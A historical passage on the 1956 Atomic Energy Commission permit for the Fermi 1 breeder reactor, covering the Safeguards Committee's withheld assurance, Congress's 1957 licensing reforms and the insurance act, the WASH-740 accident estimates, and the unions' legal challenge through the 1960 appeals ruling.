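The numbers were also open to dispute. The U.S. Supreme Court later described the building as able to contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, more than any of the experts who testified about the reactor thought at all likely. Yet in March Wayne Jens had calculated for PRDC that the energy of one hypothetical accident would equal five tons of TNT. The two figures measure different things, because much of the energy from a runaway core would melt and boil metal instead of producing a blast. To compare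 them, engineers needed to know how much of the energy would push on the walls.

Price's division had no laboratory of its own and depended for most of its information on PRDC, the Safeguards Committee and the AEC's reactor development division. Mazuzan and Walker see its recommendation as an attempt to reconcile these sources. In August, the staff did not present the commissioners with the three options available under the AEC's rules. The commissioners could announce that they intended to issue a permit and give people fifteen days to ask for a hearing, order a hearing themselves, or issue the permit first and allow thirty days for objections. In an earlier analysis of those rules, the staff had explained why advance notice would be useful. The AEC issued the permit first, as it had with its two earlier power reactors.

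### The meeting of 1 August

On 1 August, Strauss read a statement into the record about Murray's disclosure. He called the disclosure "a disregard of the best interests of our aims" and wanted the Commission to disavow it as a precedent. Murray, who was present, said he might submit a reply but never did.

The commissioners met that afternoon to decide on the permit. Price told them that everyone working on the case agreed on "what the known safety problems are" but that they differed in their "degree of optimism or pessimism" about whether PRDC could solve them. He proposed a construction permit that would require the company to resolve the problems before it received an operating licence.

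Murray asked Rogers McCullough, the chairman of the Safeguards Committee, who was there to answer questions, whether the committee had changed its views since its letter of 6 June. McCullough said that it had not. On that basis, Murray said he was "opposed to the issuance of this construction permit at this time".

Vance then asked the AEC to use the word "conditional" in both the permit and the press release. The AEC's rules already made such a permit conditional, but Vance wanted the public to understand that the AEC would not let the reactor run until it was satisfied that the reactor was safe. Newspapers in Detroit and Toledo had questioned the reactor's safety. Representative John Dingell of Michigan had put their articles into the House record, describing the AEC as "neither candid nor apparently concerned with the health of this or future generations".

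He also told his colleagues that they were doing something "that we ordinarily would not do", because the AEC would not normally issue a construction permit until an applicant had met reasonable safety requirements. "It may be some time before reasonable assurance can be obtained," he added, and waiting for it might delay a very important programme. He was willing to go ahead because he thought the chances of solving all the problems were very good. Strauss and Libby agreed.

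Strauss polled the commissioners, and the vote was three to one. Murray asked for the press release to indicate that the decision was not unanimous. The others refused, and Vance told him they should not start reporting a split vote in every piece of publicity. Murray said nothing more while the other three revised the text. They instructed Price to tell the Joint Committee before he told Michigan, PRDC or the press, and the AEC issued the permit on 4 August.

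The permit made an operating licence depend on PRDC's final hazards report. It also gave the company a year to prove it could pay for the project. A group of banks had promised $15 million, but not all the member companies had made formal commitments.

The groundbreaking was four days away. Representative Chet Holifield, a senior Democrat on the Joint Committee, said that Strauss "has decided to make good on his testimony" and asked Eisenhower to have the permit withdrawn. In a memo to the White House, Strauss answered that Holifield was ignoring the word "conditional". Cancelling the ceremony would have been embarrassing, which is some reason to suspect that Strauss had made up his mind early. The ceremony is weaker evidence about Vance and Libby. Vance's argument was about delaying the breeder programme, and he could have made it even if no ceremony had been scheduled.

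### Whether it was an override

The Safeguards Committee had unanimously withheld assurance that PRDC could operate the reactor safely. When a commission approves a project after its safety committee withholds assurance, that can count as overriding the committee, but here the commissioners were voting only on whether PRDC could build the reactor.

The AEC's own rule required the commissioners, before granting a provisional construction permit, to be satisfied that they had "information sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that a reactor of the general type could be "constructed and operated at the proposed location without undue risk" to the public. They therefore had to consider safe operation at Lagoona Beach in August 1956, even though a stricter test would follow. The committee had told them there was "insufficient information" to give assurance on almost the same point.

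The rule called for *reasonable* assurance about a *general type* of reactor, while the committee wrote about PRDC's particular reactor and did not say how much assurance it meant. The AEC could therefore find that PRDC had met the rule's weaker test without contradicting the letter. The Supreme Court later upheld the AEC's view that it could postpone its definitive safety finding until PRDC applied to operate the plant.

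Vance's remarks are harder to reconcile with the rule. If he meant the assurance needed for a construction permit, he was saying that the AEC did not have it yet but should go ahead because it probably would later. The vote would then have been a reinterpretation of the rule as well as an override, because it accepted a good chance of getting the assurance later in place of having it. But the rule also used "reasonable assurance" for the final test, and Vance may have meant that one.

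In private on 11 July, Commissioner Strauss had called the letter "an unfavorable recommendation", and Commissioner Libby had raised the possibility of deciding against the committee's advice.

However, the committee never said whether the AEC should issue a construction permit. Brooks had told Price he did not know. The committee had recommended how PRDC should raise the power once the plant was complete, so it had not ruled out construction at Lagoona Beach. The permit also withheld permission to operate, the step the committee could not vouch for. The Supreme Court later called the committee's report "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's probable safety.

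McCullough did not think the commissioners had rejected the committee's advice. A week after the vote, he wrote to the other members that his exchange with Murray had not been "clear-cut", because he could not change a unanimous opinion without consulting them. He had no changes of his own to propose. But the AEC clearly meant to tie its fast-reactor research to PRDC's project, so he felt that "the Commission has not gone against the advice of the Committee". He called the result "temporarily a happy solution", as long as everyone remembered that PRDC and the AEC still had to collect the experimental data.

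This is the best evidence against calling the vote an override, because McCullough had written the 6 June letter and knew what the members meant by it. But he was giving his personal view and only hoped that the committee agreed. At least one member probably did not, since Mazuzan and Walker say that Manson Benedict opposed the permit. McCullough was also about to join the AEC's staff, though nothing suggests that this affected his opinion. And his reason does not fully resolve the committee's doubt, stated in the letter, that even with more AEC research it was "impossible to say" whether the data would arrive in time.

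On balance, the vote counts as an "override", but only because the definition includes withheld assurance. Three commissioners approved construction although their expert committee had declined to give an assurance on a question that the Commission's own rule required them to consider. The committee had not advised against building the reactor.

The AEC also seems to have voted without asking the committee to review PRDC's July amendment and containment report, a step that might have settled the matter. The staff had based much of their case on these documents. On 28 September, McCullough told Murray that the committee's position was unchanged because it had received no new information. If that was accurate, nobody had sent it either document. Price had described a process in which his staff and the committee kept working until both were satisfied, but the commissioners voted when only the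 staff were satisfied.

### Murray's dissent and departure

Murray held to his position in the autumn. When the unions asked the AEC to suspend the permit while it heard their objections, Strauss, Libby and Vance opposed the request. Murray voted for suspension on 8 October, citing McCullough's statement to him that the committee's view had not changed.

His concern about safety is difficult to separate from his other reasons for opposing Strauss. He wanted more money for research, favoured government-built reactors and disliked the chairman. Yet he gave a specific and easily checked reason for both votes, that the experts had not changed their minds. His quarrel with Strauss may have made him more willing to speak out, but it did not affect whether the committee had enough information.

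Murray's term was due to end on 30 June 1957, and that spring Eisenhower decided not to reappoint him. Time reported that the decision would surprise nobody in Washington, because Murray had long been at odds with Strauss. It cited his opposition to the Dixon-Yates contract, a deal for private utilities to supply electricity. *The Thorn in the Admiral's Side*, a student editorial in The Harvard Crimson, had praised Murray for "airing important AEC disputes" and predicted that Strauss would do everything he could to keep him off the Commission.

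None of this establishes that Murray lost his seat because he read out the committee's letter. Eisenhower, a Republican, had ordinary political reasons to replace him. Murray was a Truman appointee and the last Democrat on the Commission, and he had opposed the administration on weapons tests and public power as well as on PRDC. He was also much safer than an employee who discloses a warning, because he had a fixed term and a vote, which he kept for a year after his testimony.

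In June 1957 Eisenhower nominated John Floberg, a lawyer who had served as an assistant secretary of the Navy under Truman. Time's *New AECommissioner* described the choice of a political independent as an obvious attempt to head off criticism from Democrats in Congress. When the Commission ruled on the unions' challenge in December 1958, Floberg joined Vance in keeping PRDC's permit in force.

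## Congress rewrites the licensing rules, 1956 to 1957

Senator Clinton Anderson responded to the permit by accusing the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings, a reference to an English royal court notorious for its secrecy. The Commission had approved Fermi 1 without publishing the Safeguards Committee's report and had given Michigan no part in the decision. Anderson promised that the Joint Committee, which he chaired, would investigate. He also wanted Congress to consider splitting the AEC into one agency to promote atomic power and another to license it.

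Representative Chet Holifield had asked President Eisenhower to have the permit withdrawn. He wanted PRDC to wait until the Safeguards Committee could make an "unequivocal report assuring the safety of the plant". The committee had doubts in June about when the data would arrive, so the wait might have been very long.

### An election-year dispute

Anderson and Holifield were Democrats, and their party had just lost a fight over who should build power reactors. The Gore-Holifield bill, under which the government would have built prototypes itself, passed the Senate by 49 votes to 40 on 12 July 1956. On 24 July the House voted 203 to 191 to send it back to committee, which killed it for that session. The Republicans won with the help of Democrats from coal-mining states, who opposed atomic power. Democratic leaders had expected to gain an election issue whether the bill passed or failed. Eleven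 days after the House vote, the AEC gave them a better issue by granting a private company a permit for a reactor that the government's own experts would not vouch for.

On 4 August, the day of the announcement, Anderson and Holifield met Leo Goodman, an official of the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, was also there. Holifield asked whether a local union could picket the groundbreaking, and Goodman said that labour law forbade it. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the two legislators and several labour leaders saw a chance to embarrass the Republicans.

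Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, also a Democrat, soon dropped out of the fight. Later in August, a study committee he had set up concluded that the permit's conditions gave "adequate safeguards", and he accepted its view. He told a columnist afterwards that he "got snagged" into the controversy after a call from Anderson.

All this is a reason to be careful with what Anderson and Holifield said about the reactor's danger, but it matters less for their complaint about secrecy, which anyone could check and the AEC conceded about two months later. In petitions filed on 31 August, the unions alleged that the AEC had "suppressed" the report. Once the commissioners learned that PRDC had had a copy since June, it was difficult to keep withholding it. They released it on 9 October and told the Joint Committee that their request for confidentiality "was a mistake".

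The admission covered only the PRDC report. On 5 October the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Fields, had refused to let the Joint Committee's staff see the equivalent reports on two water-cooled reactors, and he did not change his answer when the PRDC report came out.

### Hearings and delay

David Toll, a staff attorney whom Ramey had assigned to study the AEC's licensing, requested those reports. Toll was to consider whether the AEC should hold a public hearing on every reactor application, whether it should publish all its safety reports, and whether Congress should separate regulation from promotion. The Joint Committee published his work in April 1957 as *Study of AEC procedures and organization in licensing of reactor facilities* (1957). The AEC had begun to adjust its procedures months earlier, while he was still asking questions.

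The AEC objected to compulsory hearings mainly because they would cause delay. William Mitchell, its general counsel, thought that the existing rules were flexible enough and that Congress would find it hard to repeal a hearing requirement once it had served its purpose. He proposed that the AEC announce when it intended to grant a permit, publish a staff memorandum on the reactor's safety, its site and the applicant's finances, and hold a hearing if someone asked for one. The commissioners adopted his proposal on 12 December 1956. They could have given advance notice of PRDC's permit under the rules already in force.

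Supporters of compulsory hearings argued that the public had no other way to judge the AEC's work. The technology was changing so fast that the agency had not published detailed standards for reactors, so outsiders could not check a design against them and had to trust the staff. Mitchell was particularly troubled that a workshop at the University of Michigan had recommended a formal hearing on every power reactor while the technology was still developing. Most participants were lawyers connected with the atomic industry, whose clients would have suffered from any delay.

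The AEC could also abandon a voluntary procedure in the kind of case that had caused the dispute. The commissioners applied Mitchell's plan to two smaller reactors, one for testing and one for industrial research, at the same meeting where they adopted it. The Safeguards Committee had reviewed neither reactor, but Price assured the commissioners that it would give its views before the reactors received operating licences.

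### Published reports and candour

Price objected to publishing safety reports because he expected publication to make them less frank. He also thought the reports would be of little use to the public, since they were "written by technical men for the use of technical men". Commissioner Willard Libby feared that the AEC might lose highly qualified members of the Safeguards Committee if their individual positions became public. Lewis Strauss, the chairman, worried more about precedent. If Congress could demand internal advice on reactors because they affected public health, it could demand advice on weapons tests for the same reason.

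Some of these objections had fairly easy answers. Price suggested publishing summaries that did not identify individual members. This would have met Libby's concern, and Libby supported the idea. Thomas Murray, who had voted against PRDC's permit, argued that giving the reports to the Joint Committee set no precedent for releasing them to everyone.

Harold Vance had opposed telling the press in August that the vote was split, but he came to favour more openness. In October he suggested that when the Commission approved a reactor against the committee's recommendation, it might publish its reasons. On 28 November he told his colleagues that many Americans thought the AEC "unnecessarily secretive". If it withheld the committee's reports, he said, people would have to rely on the AEC alone to judge whether a reactor was safe.

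Before deciding whether to give Toll the reports, the commissioners consulted the committee members, whose candour was in question. Rogers McCullough, the committee's chairman, opposed giving Toll the reports, but he telephoned the other members and they agreed to hand them over. A majority did not want this to become customary. Their reluctance is better evidence for the candour argument than anything Price or Strauss said, because the members would have to write the reports, whereas the AEC also had its own embarrassment to avoid. It shows that the members disliked the prospect of disclosure, but it doesn't show that they would have written anything different.

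The AEC then made an exception and gave the Joint Committee the reports Toll had asked for. Strauss emphasised in his covering letter that the exception set no precedent.

### One agency or two

Mitchell and Price opposed splitting the AEC mainly because they thought a separate regulator would struggle to hire good scientists and engineers. They argued that such people kept up their skills by working beside researchers and would not want to join an agency that only enforced rules. The regulators would also lose their daily contact with the AEC's laboratories and with the specialists in its other divisions. Mitchell and Price also thought a single body could weigh safety against the benefits of a new industry better than two could.

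Mitchell and Price accepted that Price's division, which both licensed reactors and encouraged companies to build them, left the AEC open to criticism "whether justified or not". They suggested replacing it with a purely regulatory division and a separate office for industrial development. The regulatory division could report either to the commissioners or to the general manager. They preferred the general manager because they feared that the commissioners would otherwise have to spend too much time on administration. But the general manager also ran the AEC's reactor development, so the conflict of interest would have remained, one level higher. In January 1957 the commissioners put off any reorganisation until the Joint Committee had finished its study.

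Toll largely agreed with the AEC on this question for the time being. He thought the arguments against a separate agency were stronger in 1957 than they would be once companies were producing atomic power commercially, and he suggested Congress keep the idea under review. The objection about staff was temporary, since a growing industry would train more people who understood reactors.

Toll set out both sides of the argument on hearings and reports but leaned towards reform. He also suggested writing the Safeguards Committee into law. Anderson put all three ideas into a bill on 21 March 1957 and left the division of the AEC for later.

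### Reforms attached to an insurance bill

The AEC might have fought Anderson's bill if it had stood alone, but the agency badly wanted another bill passed, which would protect reactor companies from the cost of a catastrophe. Private insurers would offer about $60 million of cover for a reactor. Manufacturers and utilities feared that claims after a serious accident could far exceed that and bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson bill, named after the senator and Representative Melvin Price (not the AEC's Harold Price), would have the government pay up to $500 million more for each accident. It would also cap the companies' total liability at the sum of the private and public cover.

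The bill had failed to reach a vote in July 1956, after it was caught up in the dispute over Gore-Holifield. When the Joint Committee held new hearings in March 1957, Francis McCune of General Electric testified that his company would stop work on a large power plant it was building at Dresden, Illinois, if the bill did not pass. He expected other companies to reach the same conclusion.

Anderson no longer chaired the Joint Committee, because the post had passed to the House for two years, but he persuaded his colleagues to add his reforms to the insurance bill. McCune and representatives of the insurance pools backed the reforms. Another supporter, the president of an association of electrical manufacturers, said the reforms would spread information about reactor hazards. Builders and insurers had their own reasons to want a careful review, and they also needed the public to trust the result.

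Fields repeated to the commissioners the familiar objections that the reforms would reduce the AEC's control over the committee, burden its part-time members, make their reports less candid and delay licences. He still recommended that the Commission support the combined bill, and it did. The AEC still opposed compulsory hearings and published reports, but it accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

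### How bad an accident could be

Congress also had a new estimate of the damage it was insuring against. In July 1956 Anderson had asked the AEC how much harm a runaway reactor might do. The agency assigned the study to a team at Brookhaven National Laboratory led by the engineer Kenneth Downes, and the commissioners received the results on 15 March 1957. The AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* is usually known by its document number, WASH-740.

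The team imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, beside a large body of water and about thirty miles from a major city. The study was not about Fermi 1, though its site fitted that description. The imagined reactor had been running for 180 days, so its fuel held almost a full stock of radioactive fission products. The team then considered how much of this material might escape, in several kinds of weather and with particles of different sizes.

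If the containment building held, probably nobody outside would be hurt, and the public's losses would come from evacuation and unusable land. If the more volatile materials escaped along with one per cent of the strontium, the team estimated between 2 and 900 deaths. In the worst case, in which half of all the fission products escaped, the estimates ranged from 0 to 3,400 deaths, 0 to 43,000 injuries, and $500,000 to about $7 billion in property damage.

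The team called these figures "rough approximations". When it was very unsure of a value, it chose a pessimistic one, but it added that an unlucky combination of weather and other conditions could cause even more harm. It declined to set an upper limit. A 1965 update raised the estimates to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

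The probability of such an accident was even harder to estimate. Reactors had a good safety record, but there were too few of them, and they had run too briefly, to support a statistical forecast. So the team asked experts for their judgement. Some refused because they thought the calculation impossible or because a number would suggest more knowledge than they had. Those who answered put the chance of a major release outside the containment at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The team warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

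It nevertheless used the most pessimistic of them to work out an individual's risk, assuming a hundred reactors and 3,000 deaths in each accident:

100 reactors × 1/100,000 accidents per year × 3,000 deaths = 3 deaths per year on average

The United States had about 170 million people, so each person's chance of dying in a reactor accident would be roughly one in fifty million per year. The team put the risk of dying in a car accident at about one in 5,000. These averages don't show how the deaths would be spread over time. Cars kill a few people at a time, every day, whereas on these assumptions the country would have no reactor deaths for about a thousand years and then lose 3,000 people in one accident. The experts' most optimistic figure would make the risk ten thousand times smaller.

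The experts' numbers were a poor guide to Fermi 1. One of the team's listed reasons for confidence was that most reactors using slow neutrons had a prompt negative temperature coefficient, which made them inherently stable. PRDC was building a fast reactor, and the Safeguards Committee was still waiting for proof that it would have that property.

Both sides of the debate in Congress used the study. Strauss told the Joint Committee that experts thought a major accident extremely unlikely, and that the study showed why Congress should pass the insurance bill soon. Holifield argued that in the study's worst case the government could become liable for several billion dollars. The bill limited public money to $500 million. Private insurance brought the total to $560 million, less than a twelfth of the worst-case damage. In June 1956, the AEC's highest estimate of property damage for a plant of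 similar size had been $900 million. Congress kept the $500 million limit from that earlier debate.

### The Act of September 1957

Holifield was the only member of the Joint Committee to oppose the combined bill. He wanted reactors at isolated sites, and thought cheap protection from liability would encourage companies to take risks near cities. During the House debate he proposed barring the AEC from issuing a licence after an adverse report from the Safeguards Committee, which he said "would give the Reactor Committee some teeth". The House, which was struggling to keep a quorum, rejected the amendment overwhelmingly.

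His amendment would have given the experts a veto, but it might not have stopped Fermi 1, because somebody would first have had to decide whether the letter of 6 June 1956 was adverse. Strauss had privately called the letter unfavourable, while McCullough, who wrote it, believed that the Commission had not gone against it.

Eisenhower signed the bill on 2 September 1957. The licensing reforms take up less than a page of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-256* (1957):

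- The Safeguards Committee became a statutory body of up to fifteen members. The Commission appointed them for four-year terms, and they chose their own chairman.
- The committee had to review every application for a licence for a power reactor or a test reactor, as well as any other application that the Commission specifically referred to it.
- It had to submit a report on each of these applications. The report became part of the application's record and was open to the public, except where it contained classified information.
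- The Commission had to give thirty days' notice and hold a hearing on every application for a power or test reactor, whether or not anyone objected.

Under the Act, the Commission could still reject the committee's advice without explaining why, but it could no longer do so in private. If these rules had applied in August 1956, the commissioners would have had to hold a hearing on PRDC's application with the committee's letter on the record. The letter would then have been public without Michigan asking for a copy or Murray reading its conclusions aloud to a budget subcommittee.

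### A published letter

An early test of Price's warning about candour came two months later. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the government agency that soon became NASA, wanted to build a test reactor at Plum Brook, three miles south of Sandusky, Ohio. The reactor would produce up to 60 megawatts of heat and would be used partly to test nuclear fuel to failure. The Safeguards Committee sent Strauss its report on 5 November 1957, as the new Act required, in a letter headed *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957).

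The committee thought the agency could run the reactor there without appreciable hazard to the public if it restricted its experiments. But it thought the restrictions might be expensive, slow the work and rule some of it out, so the reactor would be more useful somewhere less populated. The agency had promised that the containment vessel would leak no more than 115 cubic feet a day, a rate the committee considered hard to prove and maintain. The committee was also "not convinced" that the second container around each experiment would always work.

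They also warned that the people running it might develop a "false sense of security" after a period of successful operation, and that the experiments' importance to national defence might add to the pressure for looser restrictions.

Abel Wolman, a sanitary engineer from Johns Hopkins University, agreed with all of this but went further. In remarks printed under his own name, he wrote that he "would recommend against the site on the information presently available". He thought that, given "the realities of human behavior", the agency would probably go ahead with uncertain experiments if the country needed them for defence, regardless of where it had put the reactor. He did not want the government to settle on a site "merely because an applicant has chosen it".

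Wolman's advice in the 1957 report was blunter than anything in the 1956 letter, even though the report was published. The members had settled their differences in a single text for the 1956 letter, and the AEC's staff learned of the split only afterwards, from Harvey Brooks. Anyone who read the 1957 report could see that one member opposed the site and why.

One letter is not enough to show whether publication made the committee less candid, because nobody can count the doubts its members left out. The applicant was also another government agency, and members might have been more hesitant to criticise a private company publicly. The committee as a whole again stopped short of advising against the project. NASA later ran the reactor at Plum Brook from 1961 to 1973.

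### The end of the AEC

Congress later accepted part of the AEC's complaint about delay. A 1962 amendment allowed the agency to grant an operating licence without a hearing if nobody affected by the plant asked for one. The hearing before construction was still compulsory in 1978, according to *Licensing Practices of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978).

Walker (1992) recounts in *Containing the Atom* that orders for nuclear plants grew quickly in the 1960s as more people began to worry about the environment, and that both supporters and critics of nuclear power attacked the AEC. Congress voted to abolish the agency in 1974. The following year, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over its regulatory work and a separate agency took over its research and weapons work, more than eighteen years after Anderson first proposed a split.

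## The unions' court case, 1956 to 1961

On 31 August 1956 three unions asked the AEC to suspend PRDC's construction permit and hold a public hearing on the reactor. They were the United Automobile Workers, the electrical workers and the paperworkers, and each had many members around Detroit and Toledo. Nobody had formally intervened in a licensing case before. PRDC kept building the reactor during the dispute, which lasted almost five years and reached the Supreme Court.

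### Why the unions intervened

Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, said the unions wanted experts to put "the full facts" before the public. He said that if the reactor proved safe, it had the unions' "blessing". He told an interviewer that nothing could be more tragic than to mix a dispute over safety with "an ideological discussion between public power versus private power".

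Reuther's own advisers had mixed safety with the question of whether government or private enterprise should build reactors. Shortly before the unions acted, a union official named Donald Montgomery wrote to Reuther that the time was "ripe to expose" the permit. Montgomery argued that Strauss was prepared to relax safety requirements "simply to prove his ideological point" that private enterprise would build reactors. He also thought the Safeguards Committee's report supported labour's long-standing claim that only the government could cope with the technical problems.

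Mazuzan and Walker conclude that politics and the dispute over public power helped persuade the union leaders to act. The AFL-CIO, to which all three unions belonged, had backed the failed Gore-Holifield bill for government reactors. It worked closely with the American Public Power Association, a lobbying group, where a physicist listed the technical issues for the unions to raise. Senator Anderson had suggested to Reuther that the automobile workers intervene, and the Joint Committee's staff director had offered informal technical help.

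The unions also had reason to care about the reactor itself, since their members lived and worked near it. They favoured atomic power and said so throughout the case, so it is hard to dismiss their objections as a pretext for opposing it.

### The AEC reviews its own decision

The AEC agreed on 8 October to hold a hearing but left the permit in force. Strauss had asked about the legal implications of commissioners reviewing their own decision. William Mitchell, the general counsel, answered that a hearing might reveal facts they had overlooked when making the decision, and that they could then confirm, change or reverse it. They would not examine whether their conduct in August had been legal.

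For the hearing, the AEC borrowed an examiner, Jay Kyle, from the Federal Communications Commission. Kyle would take the evidence and pass the record to the commissioners, who would decide. The AEC also set up a separate staff group to take part in the hearing, so that the people arguing there would not also advise the commissioners. Harold Price, whose division had recommended the permit, wanted this group to build a record supporting the permit. Mitchell thought the group should take no position. They compromised in December, when the AEC told the group to bring out any relevant facts that the other parties had missed.

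On 14 December Price wrote to all AEC employees and consultants about testifying. He told employees not to appear voluntarily except as witnesses for the AEC. The unions could subpoena them, but they would remain under the AEC's direction. Consultants could appear voluntarily, but Price warned that doing so might break the conflict-of-interest laws and expose them to prosecution.

Benjamin Sigal, the electrical workers' general counsel and the unions' main lawyer, protested that those laws covered claims against the government for money or property, which the unions were not making. On 25 January 1957, more than two weeks into the hearing, AEC general manager Kenneth Fields explained that the warning applied only to consultants who testified about matters they had worked on for the AEC.

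No nuclear expert testified voluntarily for the unions, so they had to build much of their technical case by questioning people who worked for the AEC or advised it. According to Mazuzan and Walker, few experts were willing to risk their careers, because the AEC controlled most of the country's nuclear work. Nobody can know how many would have volunteered without Price's letter.

The unions had more success in obtaining documents. In November 1956 they had asked for seventy-three that they considered relevant, although three of their four lawyers had no security clearance and refused to apply for one. They argued that the AEC had already shown this information to private companies, including PRDC. The AEC rejected the argument, but it reviewed the documents and declassified fifty-eight of them in whole or in part. Most of the rest contained British information.

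### Seventeen witnesses

The hearing opened in Washington on 8 January 1957, nearly an hour late because Kyle had to send for more folding chairs. It continued with interruptions until 7 August. PRDC called seven witnesses, the unions four and the AEC's staff six, and their testimony filled more than four thousand pages. Reporters lost interest as the legal and technical arguments lengthened, so few people outside the room followed the first public examination of a reactor's safety in the United States.

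Hans Bethe, PRDC's consultant, gave the most important new evidence. He argued that oscillator experiments, which the Safeguards Committee had also asked for, could reveal a dangerous instability before it occurred. For example, engineers could use tests at 50 to 100 megawatts of heat to predict that the reactor would become unstable at 300 megawatts. PRDC could therefore test its finished reactor at low power without endangering the public, and Bethe thought the results would give it all the information it needed to operate the reactor safely afterwards.

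When Sigal questioned him, Bethe said that the most important safety question was the temperature coefficient. Someone had to find out why it had been positive in EBR-I, the Idaho reactor that had partly melted, to make sure that PRDC's reactor would not have the same fault.

Manson Benedict, a member of the Safeguards Committee who had opposed the permit, read the transcript of Bethe's testimony before writing his own. He agreed that low-power tests could show "without hazard" the limits within which a reactor would be stable. But he could not yet conclude that PRDC's design was free of EBR-I's defects. He wanted PRDC to put off the tests until researchers had identified the cause of the Idaho accident and established "the validity of oscillator tests on fast reactors".

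Bethe and Benedict therefore disagreed mainly about the order of the work. Bethe would use the Michigan reactor to find out whether it was stable, while Benedict wanted proof from elsewhere that the method worked before anyone tried it near Detroit. Neither man's testimony on this point ruled out building the plant if the research came first.

Sigal then asked four other members of the committee, Rogers McCullough, Harvey Brooks, Donald Rogers and Mark Mills, whether they still agreed with the letter of 6 June 1956. All four said they did, and none withdrew the earlier recommendations, though each added that more information had become available and that experiments were progressing. In August 1956 the commissioners had heard only from McCullough that the committee's view was unchanged, but now four members had each said so on a public record.

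Ernest Acker, who chaired PRDC's finance committee, gave the longest testimony, spending five days in March explaining how the company would pay an estimated $43.2 million for research, construction and testing. Its twenty-one member companies had promised $23.5 million, and a group of banks had agreed to lend $15 million. The sister company that had designed the reactor was to contribute another $7 million in research and equipment, but its own members gave voluntarily from year to year. When Sigal asked whether the project simply relied on their interest in it, Acker replied, "We rely absolutely on that, Mr. Sigal."

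### A contract in the middle of the hearing

While Kyle was still taking evidence, the AEC announced that it had signed a contract with PRDC. The AEC would provide up to $4.45 million over three years in research, consultants' services and training, and would waive its usual charge for nuclear fuel for up to five years. These were standard terms under its programme for demonstration reactors, and the AEC and PRDC had begun negotiating well before the dispute. In its press release, the AEC pointed out that PRDC still needed a licence and that the contract did not guarantee one.

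Even so, the agency had agreed to support the project while it was supposed to be deciding whether the project could continue. Sigal called the AEC's double role "an invitation to schizophrenia". On 27 June 1957 he and Reuther took the complaint to the Joint Committee subcommittee that was considering the AEC's budget. Reuther asked it "not to authorize one cent" for the reactor until someone had built a prototype and tested it at a remote site. Some members of the Safeguards Committee had also wanted a prototype like this. The request also suited the unions' preference for public power, since the government would probably have had to pay for the prototype.

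The Joint Committee refused the first instalment, citing the Safeguards Committee members' testimony. It instead authorised the same sum, $1.5 million, for research on fast breeders in general, which it expected the AEC to do in its own laboratories.

Strauss protested in a letter to Representative Sterling Cole, a member of the Joint Committee, that PRDC had already spent "very substantial sums" because it relied on the AEC's promise of help. He wrote that the company was "in justice" entitled to the money and that the contract did not prejudge the hearing. Sigal used this letter to argue that Strauss should take no further part in the case. He also cited a speech at the August 1956 groundbreaking in which Strauss had called opposition to the permit part of an attack on "the free enterprise development of nuclear power".

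The AEC's lawyers advised Strauss that the law did not require him to withdraw, and Willard Libby thought he could still judge the case fairly. Strauss stayed out of the case anyway, and his term ended in June 1958. Libby fell ill and missed the oral argument that May, so he also stood aside. Harold Vance, the only commissioner left from the majority of August 1956, decided the case with two newcomers, John Floberg and John Graham.

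### When the AEC had to find the reactor safe

Everyone agreed that the AEC had to find the reactor would be safe before letting PRDC run it, but the unions argued that the AEC had to make the same finding before letting PRDC build it. The AEC replied that a construction permit required only a preliminary finding that the reactor would be safe to run, and that it could make the definitive finding once the plant was finished and PRDC applied for an operating licence.

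The three commissioners issued their first decision on 10 December 1958, more than two years after the unions objected. They kept the permit in force and ordered PRDC to report every three months on its safety research and every six months on its finances. They found "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could be built and operated at Lagoona Beach without undue risk to the public.

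Vance and Floberg also explained how they read the Safeguards Committee's letter, which had said only that the committee had too little information to give assurance. They took it to mean that the knowledge available in 1956 "would not support an absolute guarantee" that the reactor would have no safety problem. The committee had not asked for an absolute guarantee. Because no reactor could have met that standard, their reading made the letter much easier to reconcile with the permit.

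The two commissioners added that construction would help to remove the doubts, since PRDC would learn more as it developed the design. They promised that the company would get no operating licence until the committee's questions "have been answered to the satisfaction of the Commission". The Commission, rather than the committee, would therefore judge the answers.

In January 1959 Sigal objected to the words "will be able to be operated". The AEC's rule required assurance that a reactor "can be constructed and operated" safely, and he argued that the commissioners had replaced a finding with a prediction. The AEC's hearing staff considered this a quibble and were willing to change the wording.

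In their final decision, on 26 May 1959, the commissioners used the wording of the rule but qualified it, now finding reasonable assurance "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit". They said they would require greater assurance before issuing an operating licence. They also conceded that nobody had "positively established" that a fast breeder of this type and power could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. They expected research and experience with other fast reactors to settle the matter before PRDC finished building.

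The commissioners saw no proven need for a prototype, though they would reconsider if the research on meltdowns was inconclusive. They wrote that PRDC would save several years by building the reactor and doing research at the same time. Vance had made much the same argument in August 1956.

### The unions win on appeal

The unions challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which ruled for them two to one on 10 June 1960. Judge Henry Edgerton wrote the majority opinion in *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States* (1960), and Judge David Bazelon joined him. Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, dissented.

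The judges first had to decide whether the unions could sue, since an unfinished reactor containing no fuel could not irradiate anyone. The unions argued that construction would lead to operation, and operation to injury. Edgerton accepted this argument because he thought it highly probable that PRDC would get an operating licence if the permit stood, as the AEC itself had predicted that research would justify one.

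On the main question, Edgerton relied on a 1954 Senate exchange. Senator Hubert Humphrey had proposed an amendment that would have barred the AEC from issuing a construction permit until it had completed the procedures for a licence. Humphrey feared that once a company had invested heavily, there would be "considerable pressure" to let it operate. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who was managing the bill, assured him that a permit and a licence "are equivalent", and Humphrey withdrew the amendment. Edgerton concluded that Congress had wanted the same safety finding at both stages. He thought the court should resolve any doubt "on the side of safety" because the possible harm was so great.

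By that standard, the AEC's findings were inadequate. Edgerton read the added phrase to mean that the chance of the reactor proving safe was high enough to justify a provisional permit, which fell short of a finding that it could operate without undue risk. Predictions about what scientists would discover could not substitute for that finding.

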